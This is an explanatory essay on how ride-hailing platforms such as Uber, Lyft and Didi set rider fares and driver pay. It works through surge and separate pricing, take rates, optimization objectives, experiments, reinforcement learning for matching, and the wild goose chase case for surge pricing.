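# Ride-hailing pricing algorithms and the interests of riders and drivers

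## How ride-hailing fares and driver pay are set

Ride-hailing companies, or platforms, such as Uber, Lyft and China's Didi use a phone app to match people who want a car ride with nearby drivers. The rider pays the platform, and the platform pays the driver, who bears costs such as fuel and maintenance. The platform uses algorithms to set both the rider's fare and the driver's pay. Uber had more than 200 million active users at the end of 2025 and Lyft had nearly 30 million, according to Consumer Reports' 2026 investigation *Different Prices for the Same Ride*, and the two companies hold roughly 95 percent of the US market.

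The legal relationship between the company, driver and passenger differs from place to place. California voters decided in 2020 that drivers could remain independent contractors. The UK Supreme Court held in 2021 that Uber's drivers were workers and that their working time includes time spent waiting for a request. According to TaxiPoint's *PRINCIPAL TO AGENCY* (2026), Uber rewrote its contracts in England and Wales outside London from January 2026 so that it acts as an agent and drivers contract directly with passengers.

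### One trip, and who sees which number

After the rider enters a destination, the app shows a price for the whole trip, which the rider can accept by tapping "request". Uber says it bases this price in the United States on the trip's estimated distance and duration, traffic, weather, driver availability, and current and past demand.

The platform then offers the trip to a driver. In most US markets, the driver sees the pickup point, the dropoff point and a fare, which is the driver's pay and differs from the rider's price. Before the trip, only the platform has both figures. Uber sometimes shows the same trip to several drivers at once through a feature called Trip Radar, and the first to tap gets it.

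Either the rider's fare or the driver's pay can change after the quote if the rider adds a stop, keeps the driver waiting or passes through a toll that the quote left out. In the UK, if a trip takes at least 20 percent and ten minutes longer than predicted, Uber drops the quoted amount and recalculates the driver's pay from the route driven, according to its *Your Guide to Upfront Pricing* (2023).

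The Markup's *Secretive Algorithm Will Now Determine Uber Driver Pay in Many Cities*, published in March 2022, describes how the fare for a 20.9-mile trip in Columbus, Ohio, was divided. The rider paid $30. The driver, Sam Vance, earned $14.55, Uber received $13.49, and the rest was sales tax. Uber replied that Vance's trips did not necessarily represent its usual share.

How much of this drivers can work out afterwards depends on the company and the country. Uber emails its US drivers a weekly statement of the total that customers paid and the total it kept; it has shortened the trip receipts in its app but leaves the full versions on its website, as *Track your earnings weekly*, an Uber page, explains. UK drivers get weekly totals with no breakdown by trip, and Uber forbids them to ask passengers what they paid, according to *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (Binns, Stein and colleagues,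 2025), an audit that Oxford computer scientists carried out with UK drivers. Lyft went further in February 2024, when it began showing drivers in its major US markets what the rider paid for each ride, the fees that went to outside parties, Lyft's share and the driver's earnings. It extended this to the whole country three months later. *Platform Design, Earnings Transparency and Minimum Wage Policies* (Li, Liu and Sundararajan, 2026) reports that Lyft drivers previously saw only their own earnings for each ride.

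### From a rate card to two separate prices

Pricing reached its current form in stages. The table applies each stage's pricing to a hypothetical trip of 10 miles and 20 minutes. It assumes a 25 percent commission, no taxes or tolls, and published rates of $2 to start, $1 a mile and 20 cents a minute.

| Stage | Rider pays | Driver gets | Platform keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published rates, fixed commission | $16.00 | $12.00 | $4.00 |
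| Surge multiplier of 1.6 | $25.60 | $19.20 | $6.40 |
| Upfront fare that assumed 25 minutes; driver still on published rates | $17.00 | $12.00 | $5.00 |
| Separate pricing, one possible result | $22.00 | $11.00 | $11.00 |
| Separate pricing, another possible result | $14.00 | $15.00 | −$1.00 |

Uber began in 2010 by taking a fixed percentage of each fare. In the UK it charged riders by time and distance and kept 20 percent, later 25, so anyone with the rate card could check the calculation. Because the percentage was fixed, drivers' pay rose in proportion to the fare. Binns and colleagues point out that drivers therefore had little reason to object to high fares.

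Surge pricing began in 2011. When ride requests exceeded the number of drivers available nearby, the algorithm raised fares by a multiplier, and riders agreed to the multiplier in the app before booking. A multiplier of "1.6x" meant the standard fare plus 60 percent. In the first hours of 2016 the multiplier reached 4.9 in Washington, 6.9 in Philadelphia and 9.9 in Miami Beach, Quartz reported, and a man in Edmonton paid more than $1,000 for an hour's ride.

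In April 2016 Uber began to replace the multiplier on its standard service, UberX, with upfront pricing, a fixed fare quoted before the trip. Uber's *Upfront fares* compared the old system to booking a hotel room and being told that the real price would be 1.3X. Software computed the new fare from the expected time and distance, local traffic, and the number of riders and drivers using the app at that moment. The Next Web's *Uber wants to hide its surge pricing with upfront fares* (2016) noted that demand still raised the price, but that a small line of text under the fare had replaced the pop-up with the multiplier.

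Riders now paid a fare based on the predicted trip, but drivers still earned per-mile and per-minute rates for the actual trip, so the two amounts differed whenever the prediction was wrong. An Uber spokesman told Fortune (2016) that they might differ "slightly from time to time" and that Uber more often underestimated a trip and covered the shortfall itself, but he gave no figures.

Uber once let drivers in California set their own fare multiplier. It withdrew the feature as the state reopened after the pandemic because, it said, 80 percent of riders matched with a driver asking for more than the standard fare declined and did not request another Uber.

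Under separate pricing, the platform sets the rider's fare and the driver's pay independently, and neither is a fixed share of the other, so the gap between them does not come only from prediction error. *Driver Surge Pricing* (Garg and Nazerzadeh, 2019) already modeled this as current practice; Nazerzadeh worked at Uber as well as at a university. The paper also describes Uber's change from paying drivers a surge multiplier to paying them a flat sum. Under the new system, "$7.8" on a driver's map added $7.80 to any trip from that area, short or long, with some adjustment for very long ones.

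Uber next moved drivers from pay based on time and distance to an algorithmic offer for each trip. The change had reached 24 US cities by March 2022 and most US markets by August 11 of that year, according to Uber's *Rider price and driver fare*. The company told drivers that pay would now also reflect factors such as demand at the destination, that short trips would generally pay more and long ones less, and that it would stop posting rates per mile and minute. In *More choice on trip requests*, Uber argued that drivers did not need the rates because they would see the fare on every request.

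British drivers had received upfront offers since October 2020. The larger change came to London around the start of February 2023, when Uber began to set those offers using additional factors, such as the distance to the pickup and how busy the destination was. The App Drivers and Couriers Union called a protest for February 7. Uber now tells drivers on its UK site that there is "no longer a direct link" between what it charges riders and what drivers earn. Lyft has restored a looser link by guaranteeing drivers, since 2024, at least 70 percent of what their riders pay after outside fees. The guarantee applies to each week's total, so a driver can still receive less than 70 percent on a single trip.

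British drivers and researchers usually call the 2023 change "dynamic pricing", but the term covers any algorithmic price that rises or falls with market conditions. Uber's UK guide gives the example of a short trip priced lower because many drivers are in the area. Surge pricing is the form of dynamic pricing that raises fares when drivers are scarce, as the New Year multipliers did. The London change was distinctive because it separated the driver's pay from the passenger's fare. One driver in the Binns study asked a passenger what she had paid and learned that it was £64, of which he was getting £32. Under the old 25 percent commission, he would have received £48.

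In personalized pricing, the platform sets a price or discount using data about the individual rider or a group it has placed the rider in. For example, it may send an offer to win back someone who has not used the app for a while. Uber and Lyft say they personalize only promotions, never the underlying fare, but Consumer Reports questions whether market conditions alone explain the different prices its volunteers saw for the same trip.

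### Measuring the split and the gain

The take rate is the share of the rider's fare that the platform keeps, but people often calculate it differently. On six test trips that Consumer Reports arranged with Mohamed Drissi, a driver in Portland, Oregon, Drissi received $66.73 and Uber received $58.41. Uber's take rate was therefore about 46 percent, excluding government fees but counting insurance costs as part of its share. Uber says its US average is around 20 percent, excluding insurance, taxes and other third-party fees. Calculations also differ in how they treat promotions. If a coupon reduces a $20 fare to $18, the take rate can be based on either amount. Binns and colleagues use the full fare because they consider it Uber's real valuation of the trip, while Uber subtracts promotions in the weekly averages it gives drivers.

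Economists use surplus to measure how much better off a trip leaves the rider and the driver. Rider surplus is the most riders would have been willing to pay minus what they paid. A rider who would have paid up to $25 but paid $16 has a surplus of $9. Receipts don't show the most a rider would have paid, so researchers have to infer it. Cohen, Hahn and colleagues did this in *Using Big Data to Estimate Consumer Surplus* by measuring how demand for UberX responded to different surge prices. Driver surplus is what drivers earned minus the least they would have accepted for the work. A driver who earns $12 from a trip but would have done it for $9 has a surplus of $3.

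Pay per trip does not reflect standby time, which is the time a driver spends logged in and available but without a trip. Uber does not pay for standby time in the UK. Binns and colleagues put average pay between 2020 and 2024 at £29.46 an hour when counting only the time from acceptance to dropoff, and at £15.98 an hour when standby is included. Both figures are before fuel, insurance and car maintenance. Utilization is the share of logged-in time that a driver spends on trips, and some researchers count the drive to the pickup as time on a trip. Li and colleagues could not observe standby in Lyft's data, so they divide the time with a passenger by the time from acceptance to dropoff, which gives a higher figure than dividing by all logged-in time.

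### Accepting a price and approving of the rule

Platforms have often answered complaints about prices by saying that riders and drivers chose to accept the terms. During a strike on the London Underground, Uber wrote, "No one has to travel when surge pricing is in effect." In 2016 it argued to Fortune that riders had agreed to their fare and drivers to their pay terms, so it owed neither of them the difference between the two. A UK driver who challenged the company over this difference recalled being told, "you saw the upfront price, you took it, that means you accept it."

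That answer conflates three things that do not always occur together. A person can accept a price, or accept it with full information, knowing what the trip will cost or pay and what it will involve. A person can also endorse the rule that set the price, meaning they approve of it and know how it works.

Tapping "request" or "accept" shows only that a person preferred the trip at that price to their other options at that moment, given what was on the screen. Sometimes they had very few other options. Gretchen Forsyth, a legally blind 75-year-old woman near Las Vegas, told Consumer Reports that she feels "trapped" by the lack of other reliable transport. A driver in the Binns study said "we all agreed" to the new pay system "because we do not have any other option".

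Tapping to accept an offer also does not show that the person understood it. Riders had to agree to those New Year multipliers, but Quartz reported that some did not fully understand how a high one would affect their bill. Vance, the Columbus driver, said he usually had a second or two to claim a trip on Trip Radar, which was too little time to read the details. He once rushed to accept a five-hour round trip to Cleveland for $90, which would usually have paid at least $140 under the old rates.

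Upfront pricing partly fixed this. Riders now see a total fare instead of a multiplier, and drivers see the pay and destination before deciding whether to take a trip, which they had long asked for. But riders can no longer see how far demand has raised the fare, and drivers no longer have a rate card. Both have a better idea of the price of their next trip than they did in 2015, but they know less about how it is set.

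Economists infer surplus from the prices people accept and refuse, so it doesn't measure what people think of how those prices are set. A large rider surplus means that riders did much better with the trip at that price than without it, which is a real benefit. They may still object to how the platform set the price, or think a different rule would have served them better. Conversely, a rider who turns down a doubled fare and takes the bus may still consider surge pricing a fair way to allocate scarce cars.

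In April 2026, Consumer Reports asked a nationally representative sample of 2,183 US adults how the money from a ride should be divided. More than half said that most or all of it should go to the driver, 25 percent favored an equal split between driver and company, and 2 percent thought the company should get most or all of it. Counts of completed trips can't show whether people approve of a rule for dividing fares, so finding out requires asking them. For their approval to count as endorsement, they must also know how the rule works, including, in this case, that the platform pays for insurance out of its share.

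## What the pricing algorithm maximizes and how it learns

A pricing algorithm compares possible fares and pay offers by their effect on its objective. The company picks the objective, and different objectives lead to different prices in the same market. A ride-hailing company could reasonably pick any of these:

- completed trips
- gross bookings, the total value of the rides that riders book, before the platform pays its drivers
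- revenue, meaning here what the platform keeps after paying drivers (company accounts sometimes count the whole fare)
- profit, which is revenue minus the platform's other costs, such as insurance and support staff
- long-run profit, which adds up profit over months or years and so includes the effect of today's prices on whether riders and drivers come back
- total surplus, the sum of rider surplus, driver surplus and the platform's profit

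### The same market under different objectives

Suppose riders in a town request 100 − 2p rides an hour when the fare is p dollars. Nobody requests a ride at $50, and each dollar off the fare brings two more requests. Drivers will serve 3w rides an hour when the pay is w dollars a ride, so each extra dollar of pay brings three more rides. The platform has no costs apart from driver pay, so its revenue, meaning fares minus driver pay, equals its profit.

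An extra ride adds to total surplus if the rider would pay more for it than the driver would need to earn. Total surplus is therefore highest when fare and pay both equal the price that clears the market, where 100 − 2p = 3p. That price is $20, at which riders take 60 rides an hour and the platform earns nothing. A company that wanted as many trips as possible without losing money would set the same prices, because providing more than 60 rides an hour would mean paying drivers more than riders pay. If investors covered its losses, it could charge riders $10 and pay drivers $26.67 per ride, which would produce 80 rides an hour and lose about $1,333 an hour.

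Now suppose the platform is a monopolist that maximizes profit and takes a fixed 25 percent commission. If enough drivers are available, its hourly profit at fare p is 0.25 × p × (100 − 2p), which peaks at a fare of $25. At that fare, riders take 50 rides an hour, drivers get $18.75 per ride, and the platform earns $312.50 an hour. The same fare also maximizes gross bookings, because the platform's share is a fixed fraction of them.

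The same monopolist earns much more profit under separate pricing. To sell Q rides an hour, it can charge up to 50 − Q/2 per ride and needs to pay drivers only Q/3, so its profit is (50 − Q/2 − Q/3) × Q. This peaks at 30 rides, with a fare of $35, pay of $10 and a profit of $750. The take rate is 71 percent, and the example assumes no insurance, fees or promotions.

| Objective and pricing rule | Fare | Pay | Rides | Rider surplus | Driver surplus | Platform profit | Total surplus |
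|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total surplus, or trips without a loss | $20.00 | $20.00 | 60 | $900 | $600 | $0 | $1,500 |
| Gross bookings, separate pricing, lowest workable pay | $25.00 | $16.67 | 50 | $625 | $417 | $417 | $1,458 |
| Profit, 25 percent commission | $25.00 | $18.75 | 50 | $625 | $521 | $313 | $1,458 |
| Profit, separate pricing | $35.00 | $10.00 | 30 | $225 | $150 | $750 | $1,125 |

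All amounts except the fare and pay are per hour, and the surplus columns are rounded. At $18.75, drivers would serve 56 rides but riders request only 50, so the driver surplus in that row assumes that the rides go to the drivers willing to accept the lowest pay.

When the profit-maximizing monopolist switches from a commission to separate pricing, it gains $437.50 an hour, while riders lose $400 and drivers lose about $371. The losses exceed the gain because 20 rides that were worth taking no longer happen.

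Separate pricing can also create rides. Suppose a rider would pay at most $20 for a trip that no driver will do for less than $16. A 25 percent commission leaves the driver $15 at best, so the trip doesn't happen. If the platform can instead charge the rider $19 and pay the driver $16, the trip happens and all three parties gain. How often each effect occurs depends on a city's riders and drivers.

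The best fare and pay for the platform also depend on its costs and time horizon. Suppose a monopolist sets fares and pay separately, and insurance costs it $5 a ride. If it maximizes revenue, it keeps the fare at $35 and pay at $10. If it maximizes profit, it raises the fare to $36.50 and cuts pay to $9. With no insurance cost, but with each ride today leading to $10 of profit later because satisfied riders return, long-run profit peaks at a fare of $32 and pay of $12. The platform gives up $30 an hour now for a larger gain later. Uber (2018) used a long horizon when it valued new riders and drivers. In its slides, the company calculated their lifetime value from projected gross bookings over 24 months, a profit margin and a factor for market balance.

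Competition narrows these gaps. If a rival with plenty of cars charged riders $24 and paid drivers $18, a platform charging $35 and paying $10 would lose both. Uber's *Algorithmic Transparency Report 2026* says that many US drivers keep several apps open and take the offer that suits them best. On the riders' side, *Order Acquisition Under Competitive Pressure* (Shi, Ke and colleagues, 2025) describes aggregator apps that list several ride services and preselect the cheapest few. Most passengers leave that selection alone, so a service that isn't among the cheapest loses orders. The paper, whose authors work at Didi, treats coupons as a way to get into the preselected group. In the US, where Uber and Lyft hold nearly the whole market, each company faces one large rival, along with taxis, buses and people's own cars.

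### Predicting requests and acceptances

A real company has to estimate the two curves that the town's platform knew exactly, and they change from street to street and minute to minute. In *Let's Talk About Lyft Pricing*, Patil (2026), who runs Lyft's marketplace, says Lyft's algorithm responds to the number of drivers nearby, the number of people requesting rides, the time and the traffic. Patil also says that prices two minutes apart can differ meaningfully.

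Part of the work is forecasting travel times and demand. Uber does this with machine learning, in which software finds patterns in past trips and applies them to new ones. One of its tools is the decision tree, which predicts whether traffic will be slow from the answers to a series of yes-or-no questions about factors such as the hour, weather and location.

The platform also has to predict whether a driver will take a particular trip. Uber's *Algorithmic Transparency Report 2025* (2025), which covers Europe, describes a natural experiment in Poland. In 2021 Uber began showing drivers in Warsaw more about each trip before they accepted it, including the estimated earnings and the postcodes where it started and ended. Drivers in Krakow saw no change. Both cities still used a basic pricing model, based mainly on time, distance and surge. The share of requests that ended in a completed trip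 fell significantly in Warsaw compared with Krakow, because drivers turned down trips they could now see were bad. Uber gives no figures for the fall.

Uber concludes that when offers show trip details, prices need to reflect how appealing each trip is. The comparison supports the claim that this information led drivers to refuse underpriced trips, but it didn't test whether Uber's newer pricing was the best remedy or whether a higher published rate for unpopular trips would also have worked.

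A forecast of how many people will request rides at the usual fare doesn't tell the company what will happen if it changes the fare. For that it needs elasticities. The elasticity of demand is the percentage by which requests fall when the fare rises 1 percent, and the elasticity of supply is the percentage by which the rides drivers will serve increase when pay rises 1 percent. In the example town, demand elasticity is 0.67 at a $20 fare and 2.33 at $35, while supply elasticity is always 1. Under separate pricing, the monopolist's profit peaks where

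fare × (1 − 1/demand elasticity) = pay × (1 + 1/supply elasticity).

The left side of the equation is the fare from one more ride, minus the revenue lost by slightly cutting every rider's fare to attract another rider. The right side is the driver's pay for that ride, plus the amount added to the pay bill by slightly raising every driver's pay to attract another driver. At a fare of $35 and pay of $10, both sides equal $20. When a rival opens, riders and drivers leave more readily, so both elasticities rise and the fare and pay that solve the equation move closer together.

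Past prices are a poor guide to elasticity because fares rise when demand does. Say the town's riders request 60 rides in a quiet hour at $20. After a concert, demand jumps to 180 − 2p rides at a fare of p dollars, the fare rises to $40, and riders request 100 rides. They would have requested 140 at $20, so the higher fare discouraged 40 rides. A program that simply compared the two hours would estimate that doubling the fare added 40 rides.

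### Experimenting on a live market

Companies therefore experiment with prices and incentives. The usual method online is an A/B test, which randomly gives some users one version of a product and the rest another. It works badly when the users share drivers. If half the riders in a city get a discount, they request more cars, leaving fewer for the other half. The test then exaggerates the discount's effect, because some of the discounted riders' extra trips replace trips the other riders would have taken.

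A switchback test gets around this by changing the whole market at once. The company might run the old algorithm across a city for an hour and the new one for the next, picking the order at random, then compare the hours after repeating this for weeks. *A Better Match for Drivers and Riders* (2023) reports that Lyft evaluated a new matching algorithm this way over several weeks in most of its markets. However, drivers start each hour where the previous algorithm sent them, so one algorithm can affect the other's results. Hour-by-hour tests also can't detect a driver who quits after three months of lower pay, so a company that tests only this way learns much more about short-run responses than about long-run ones.

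*Practical Marketplace Optimization at Uber Using Causally-Informed Machine Learning* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a live system that combines forecasts, experiments and an explicit objective. Each week it divides a budget for driver incentives and rider promotions among cities and programs. Uber's staff used to do this in spreadsheets, based on experience and earlier allocations.

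First, a neural network, a program that learns to make predictions by adjusting many internal weights, predicts how riders and drivers will respond to different levels of spending. It trains on A/B tests as well as ordinary records, which can mislead because bigger cities get bigger budgets and a major sporting event changes a whole week. Next, a simpler set of curves approximates the network's predictions. Uber's engineers force these curves to follow two rules: more spending never reduces the result, and each extra dollar adds no more than the one before. They also pull the curves toward the returns measured in experiments, after correcting for effects the groups had on each other. Finally, an optimizer searches for the budget split that scores highest, with limits on each program and a penalty for moving too far from a reference allocation.

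This system doesn't set fares, but its incentives and promotions change what drivers earn and what riders pay. The objective in its central equation is a placeholder for some quantity the business values. The paper names gross bookings and net income (accounting profit) as two important company metrics, because Uber gives investors guidance on its performance each quarter.

### Learning the value of what happens next

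The town example left out location. In a real city each trip moves a car, so a decision that is good for one rider may leave the next without a driver. *Learned spatial opportunity cost admission for ride-hailing with calibrated thresholds* (Mo, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with one idle car downtown and a passenger who offers $19 for a ride to the airport.

If the car takes the $19 ride, it has an 80 percent chance of a $20 return fare, worth $16 on average. If it stays, it may get a later airport ride that pays $100. An average of 0.36 such requests arrive, and the chance of at least one is about 30 percent. The car can serve only one, so waiting is worth $30.23 on average. Taking the ride therefore gives up $30.23 − $16 = $14.23 in expected future income. The $19 fare is more than that, so the operator should accept. Simply multiplying 0.36 by $100 would overvalue waiting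 at $36, put the loss at $20, and lead the operator to wrongly refuse the ride.

Mo and colleagues take fares as given and study only which rides to accept. An algorithm that set fares could use the same $14.23 as part of the trip's cost.

Reinforcement learning is a way to estimate such future values from experience when a city is too complicated to work out by hand. It has four parts:

- The state describes the situation, such as where the cars are, how many requests are waiting and what time it is.
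- The action is what the algorithm can choose, such as which driver to match or what fare to charge.
- The reward is the number the algorithm receives after each action.
- The value function gives the total reward to expect from a state onward, usually with later rewards counting for less.

A pricing algorithm learns to maximize whatever its reward measures, such as the number of completed trips or the platform's margin.

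Uber's *Reinforcement Learning for Modeling Marketplace Balance*, published in July 2025, explains how the company uses the technique to match drivers with riders. A neural network estimates how valuable it is for a driver to be at a given place and time. After each trip, training moves the old estimate toward a new target:

target = γ^(time to pickup) × reward + γ^(time to destination) × value of the driver's next state.

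The discount factor γ is slightly below 1, so later rewards count for less. Suppose it is 0.99 per minute, pickup is 5 minutes away and the trip ends 20 minutes from now. If the trip has a reward of 10 and the destination has a value of 30, the target is about 9.5 + 24.5 = 34. If the old estimate was 30, the network raises it. If the driver instead spends those 20 minutes idle and ends up somewhere with the same value of 30, the target is only 24.5, because idling has a reward of zero. Over many trips, the network learns low values for places where drivers often sit idle.

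This method, called temporal-difference learning, improves each estimate by comparing it with the one that follows. Uber retrains the network every week on records of completed trips and idle periods. It doesn't let the network experiment freely on live trips, partly because the network's decisions affect real people. The matching algorithm then favors trips that take drivers to higher-value places, which changes where trips happen and produces new training records. If the network's predictions start to drift from what drivers actually experience, the matching algorithm automatically gives those predictions less weight.

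In switchback tests around the world, the change raised driver earnings by 0.52 percent, or about 10 cents on every $20, and cut rider cancellations by 2.2 percent. Uber has deployed it in more than 400 cities. The system doesn't set fares, but Uber notes that shortsighted matching can cause surge pricing elsewhere in a city.

Didi and Lyft also use reinforcement learning to match riders with drivers. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes Didi's system, in which reinforcement learning estimates the long-run value of each possible match and a conventional optimizer then chooses the matches. According to the survey, the reliably measured gains are around one percent because Didi's earlier system was already strong. Lyft's version updates in real time and estimates drivers' future earnings to find better matches.

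### What the reward contains in pricing research

Researchers have gone further in simulation and let reinforcement learning set the price. Kadem, Ameli and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic multi-agent deep reinforcement learning-based pricing and incentivization approach*, simulate a three-hour morning rush on a standard test network modeled on Sioux Falls, South Dakota. Every 20 minutes a ridesharing company sees how many riders want to leave from and travel to each point, how many vehicles are free there, and the time. It picks one price factor for each origin and one for each destination, both no higher than 2. A trip's multiplier is the average of the two, so an origin factor of 1.6 and a destination factor of 1.0 give a fare 1.3 times the base fare. The reward is

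(rides served × fare, summed over all routes) − the cost of operating the vehicles.

The pricing algorithm maximizes the company's profit. The reward has no term for rider surplus, so a traveler who can't afford the fare and takes the bus counts only as a lost fare. It has no term for driver surplus either, and the simulated drivers follow every instruction, so low pay can't make them leave. Riders' waiting time affects the reward indirectly, because simulated travelers choose between cars, transit and shared rides partly by how long each takes.

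The same simulation contains a second learning program, which represents a public authority and sets discounts on bus and metro fares. Kadem and colleagues train separate versions of it to reduce travelers' total costs, reduce emissions, or spread benefits more evenly. Developers can therefore use reinforcement learning for public goals as readily as for profit, if they define a reward for those goals.

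Shi and colleagues, the Didi researchers, reward their algorithm for orders. It adjusts how freely a ride service hands out coupons on an aggregator app as rivals change their prices. Its reward at each step is

the probability that the service completes each ride, summed over all requests.

A $10 ride and a $50 ride count the same in the score that guides the algorithm's training. The service may spend only a set share of its bookings on coupons, and the score falls if the algorithm exceeds that share. Going 10 percent over the target lowers the score as much as losing about 10.5 percent of the orders in the best achievable result, while underspending carries no penalty. The score leaves out driver pay, waiting time and riders' savings, though riders do gain from the coupons.

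The researchers tested this only in a simulator they had built. In the scenario where rivals changed prices most often, the algorithm missed its spending target by 0.3 percentage points, compared with 0.7 for the best practical alternative. They left passengers' responses to coupons and the long-run balance of supply and demand to future work, so the algorithm controlled its budget well in a simulated market, but its effect on a real one is still unknown.

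In their review of earlier studies, Kadem and colleagues cite many pricing methods that maximize profit, but also some that maximize social welfare and others that take riders' and drivers' costs into account.

### When the platform owns the cars

A company that runs its own fleet, such as a robotaxi operator, has no driver pay to set. Suppose the town's platform replaces its drivers with robotaxis that cost $10 a ride to run. It now maximizes (p − 10) × (100 − 2p), which peaks at $800 an hour, before the cost of buying the cars, with a $30 fare and 40 rides an hour. Total surplus, which no longer includes driver surplus, would peak at a $10 fare and 80 rides an hour, so the company and its riders still have conflicting interests in the fare. If the fleet could serve only 30 rides an hour, the profit-maximizing fare would be $35, the same as under separate pricing with human drivers.

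Xu and Yan (2025), in *Dispatching and Pricing in Two-Sided Spatial Queues*, model a platform with a fixed fleet. The platform maximizes revenue minus the cost of running busy and idle cars and minus penalties for the time riders spend waiting for a match and then for the car. The waiting penalties account for riders' interests directly, which a pure profit objective doesn't do, but they apply only to riders who accept the price. A rider who gives up because the fare is too high never joins the queue and adds nothing to the penalties. Xu and Yan calculate their solution from assumed demand, without reinforcement learning, and test it in simulation.

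A platform that maximizes profit can end up lowering its prices. In *On-Trip Matching and Pricing for Shared Rides*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026) study a service that can add a second rider after the first has set off. In simulations with Chicago data, this option raised the platform's profit and the share of riders it matched, while lowering the average quoted price. The platform passed on part of the saving from sharing because lower prices brought in more riders to match. The model leaves out driver pay and how drivers reach their passengers, so it can't show whether drivers would also gain.

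### What companies have disclosed about live pricing

Uber, Lyft and Didi have said much more about how they match riders with drivers than about how they set fares. Uber says in its 2026 transparency report that its pricing technology "strives to optimize match rates" and to keep trips affordable for riders and worthwhile for drivers. The match rate is the share of requests matched with a driver, and different combinations of fares and pay can produce the same rate. In the example town, it is 100 percent both with a $20 fare and $20 pay and with a $35 fare and $10 pay. Uber doesn't publish a formula showing how it weights match rates, affordability, driver earnings and its own profit.

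The same report describes machine learning that makes predictions for Uber's pricing algorithms. It mentions reinforcement learning once, among the techniques the company uses to develop new features and policies, without connecting it to fares. Uber's job advertisement *Staff Machine Learning Engineer* is for a position on the team responsible for real-time driver pay, and the work includes deep learning, causal modeling and reinforcement learning. This doesn't establish that reinforcement learning sets any driver's pay today. The advertisement also refers to "multi-objective optimizations", which suggests that the team balances several goals.

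Lyft's public account of its fares mostly lists inputs. According to a 2018 O'Reilly conference listing for a talk by Ashivni Shekhawat, then a Lyft data scientist who worked on pricing, Lyft ran its marketplace with a mix of online learning (updating estimates as new data arrives), optimization, and control theory (the mathematics of keeping a changing system near a target). Didi's documented live use of reinforcement learning is in dispatch, and the results for its coupon algorithm come only from the simulator.

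The closest example of a sequential decision model setting live prices comes from trucking. Uber Freight, which connects truck drivers with companies that have loads to move, set truckers' rates with a Markov decision process, the framework of states, actions and rewards that reinforcement learning also uses. It chose this approach because it had to revise its offers over time, and later decided the algorithm needed to change. A company can solve such a model from estimated probabilities without reinforcement learning, so even this case doesn't show that a policy learned through trial and feedback set the prices.

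None of these documents from Uber, Lyft or Didi states that reinforcement learning sets live ride fares. They also leave basic questions about the calculation unanswered. In a 2026 letter citing the Consumer Reports findings, US Senator Lee's office asked for separate explanations of how the company calculates a rider's fare and a driver's pay, including every category of data used for each. It also asked whether the company now calculates the two independently and, if so, when that began, who approved it and why.

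## How surge pricing balances riders and drivers

When few drivers are free, raising the fare can increase the number of trips that the same drivers complete. The economic case for surge pricing rests largely on this effect, which arises because drivers spend time driving to pickups, a factor the example town left out. Castillo, Knoepfle and Weyl analyze the effect with Uber's data in *Surge Pricing Solves the Wild Goose Chase* (2017); Knoepfle worked for Uber. In what they call a wild goose chase, the platform runs short of idle drivers and sends each one a long way to the next rider. Drivers then spend more time on the road without a passenger, which leaves even fewer of them idle.

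### The wild goose chase in numbers

Every working driver is idle, on the way to a pickup or carrying a rider. Suppose the platform completes Q trips an hour, and each takes T hours of driving to the pickup and t hours with the rider on board. At any moment, TQ drivers are then heading to a pickup and tQ are carrying riders. With L drivers in total and I of them idle,

L = I + TQ + tQ, so Q = (L − I) / (T(I) + t).

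Pickup time, T(I), depends on the number of idle drivers because the nearest one is likely to be closer when there are more of them. When fewer drivers are idle, more are busy, which raises the top of the fraction, but pickups take longer, which raises the bottom. Once idle drivers are scarce enough, the longer pickups outweigh the extra busy drivers and the number of trips falls.

Suppose there are 100 drivers, trips last 15 minutes, and a pickup takes 1/√I hours when I drivers are idle, so quadrupling the number of idle drivers halves the pickup time. Suppose also that riders request 328 − 4p − 4m rides an hour when the fare is p dollars and the pickup takes m minutes. An extra minute of waiting then puts off as many riders as an extra dollar on the fare.

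| Fare | Idle drivers | Heading to a pickup | Carrying riders | Pickup time | Trips per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20.00 | 4 | 64 | 32 | 30 minutes | 128 |
| $26.00 | 19 | 39 | 42 | 13.7 minutes | 169 |
| $41.50 | 50 | 18 | 32 | 8.5 minutes | 128 |

At $20 the market is in a wild goose chase. If pickups took 13.7 minutes at that fare, riders would request about 193 rides an hour, but 100 drivers can complete at most 169. The extra requests use up idle drivers and lengthen pickups to 30 minutes, when enough riders give up, and drivers complete only 128 trips an hour. A fare of $26 discourages some of those requests, and the same drivers complete 169 trips an hour. At $41.50 they complete 128, with half the drivers idle and pickups taking about 8.5 minutes.

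Riders gain from the first increase because they pay $6 more and save about 16 minutes, which they value at $16. At $41.50 they are no better off than in the chase, because they save 21.5 minutes but pay $21.50 more. Drivers, who pay a 25 percent commission, earn about $19 an hour at the lowest fare, $33 at the middle one and $40 at the highest. Castillo and colleagues prove more generally that a higher fare during a chase raises total surplus, driver surplus and the platform's revenue, but riders as a group gain only if the time they save is worth more than the extra they pay. They also prove that a high enough fare always ends a chase.

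Low earnings make a chase worse. If 10 of the 100 drivers go home while the fare is $20, pickup times rise to almost 37 minutes and trips fall to about 101 an hour. The market has lost 10 percent of its drivers and 21 percent of its trips, so each remaining driver earns less and has more reason to leave. Taxis that people hail on the street don't have this problem, because the ride starts as soon as the driver finds a passenger.

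The formula ignores how idle cars are spread across a city. *The Increasing Gap Dynamics in a General Spatial Matching Model* (Fielbaum, Cominetti and Correa, 2026) shows that sending the nearest car opens up gaps. If four idle cars are spaced evenly around an 8-kilometer ring road, a new rider is on average 0.5 kilometers from the nearest one. Then one car leaves with a rider, which creates a 4-kilometer gap, and another becomes free halfway along one of the 2-kilometer gaps. There are still four idle cars, but the average distance is now 0.69 kilometers. Half of new riders will appear in the long gap, and serving any of them removes a car from its edge, which usually widens it. In simulations with Manhattan data, this process set off wild goose chases.

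### Evidence from Manhattan

Castillo and colleagues tested the theory on Uber trips in Manhattan from December 2016 to February 2017. They grouped half-hour periods by how many drivers were working and compared the number of trips with pickup times. Trips rose with pickup time up to roughly five minutes and then fell, as the formula predicts. The fall was clearest when few drivers were working. At the busiest times, trips only leveled off, which the researchers take as a sign that Uber's algorithm was avoiding chases when most people were traveling.

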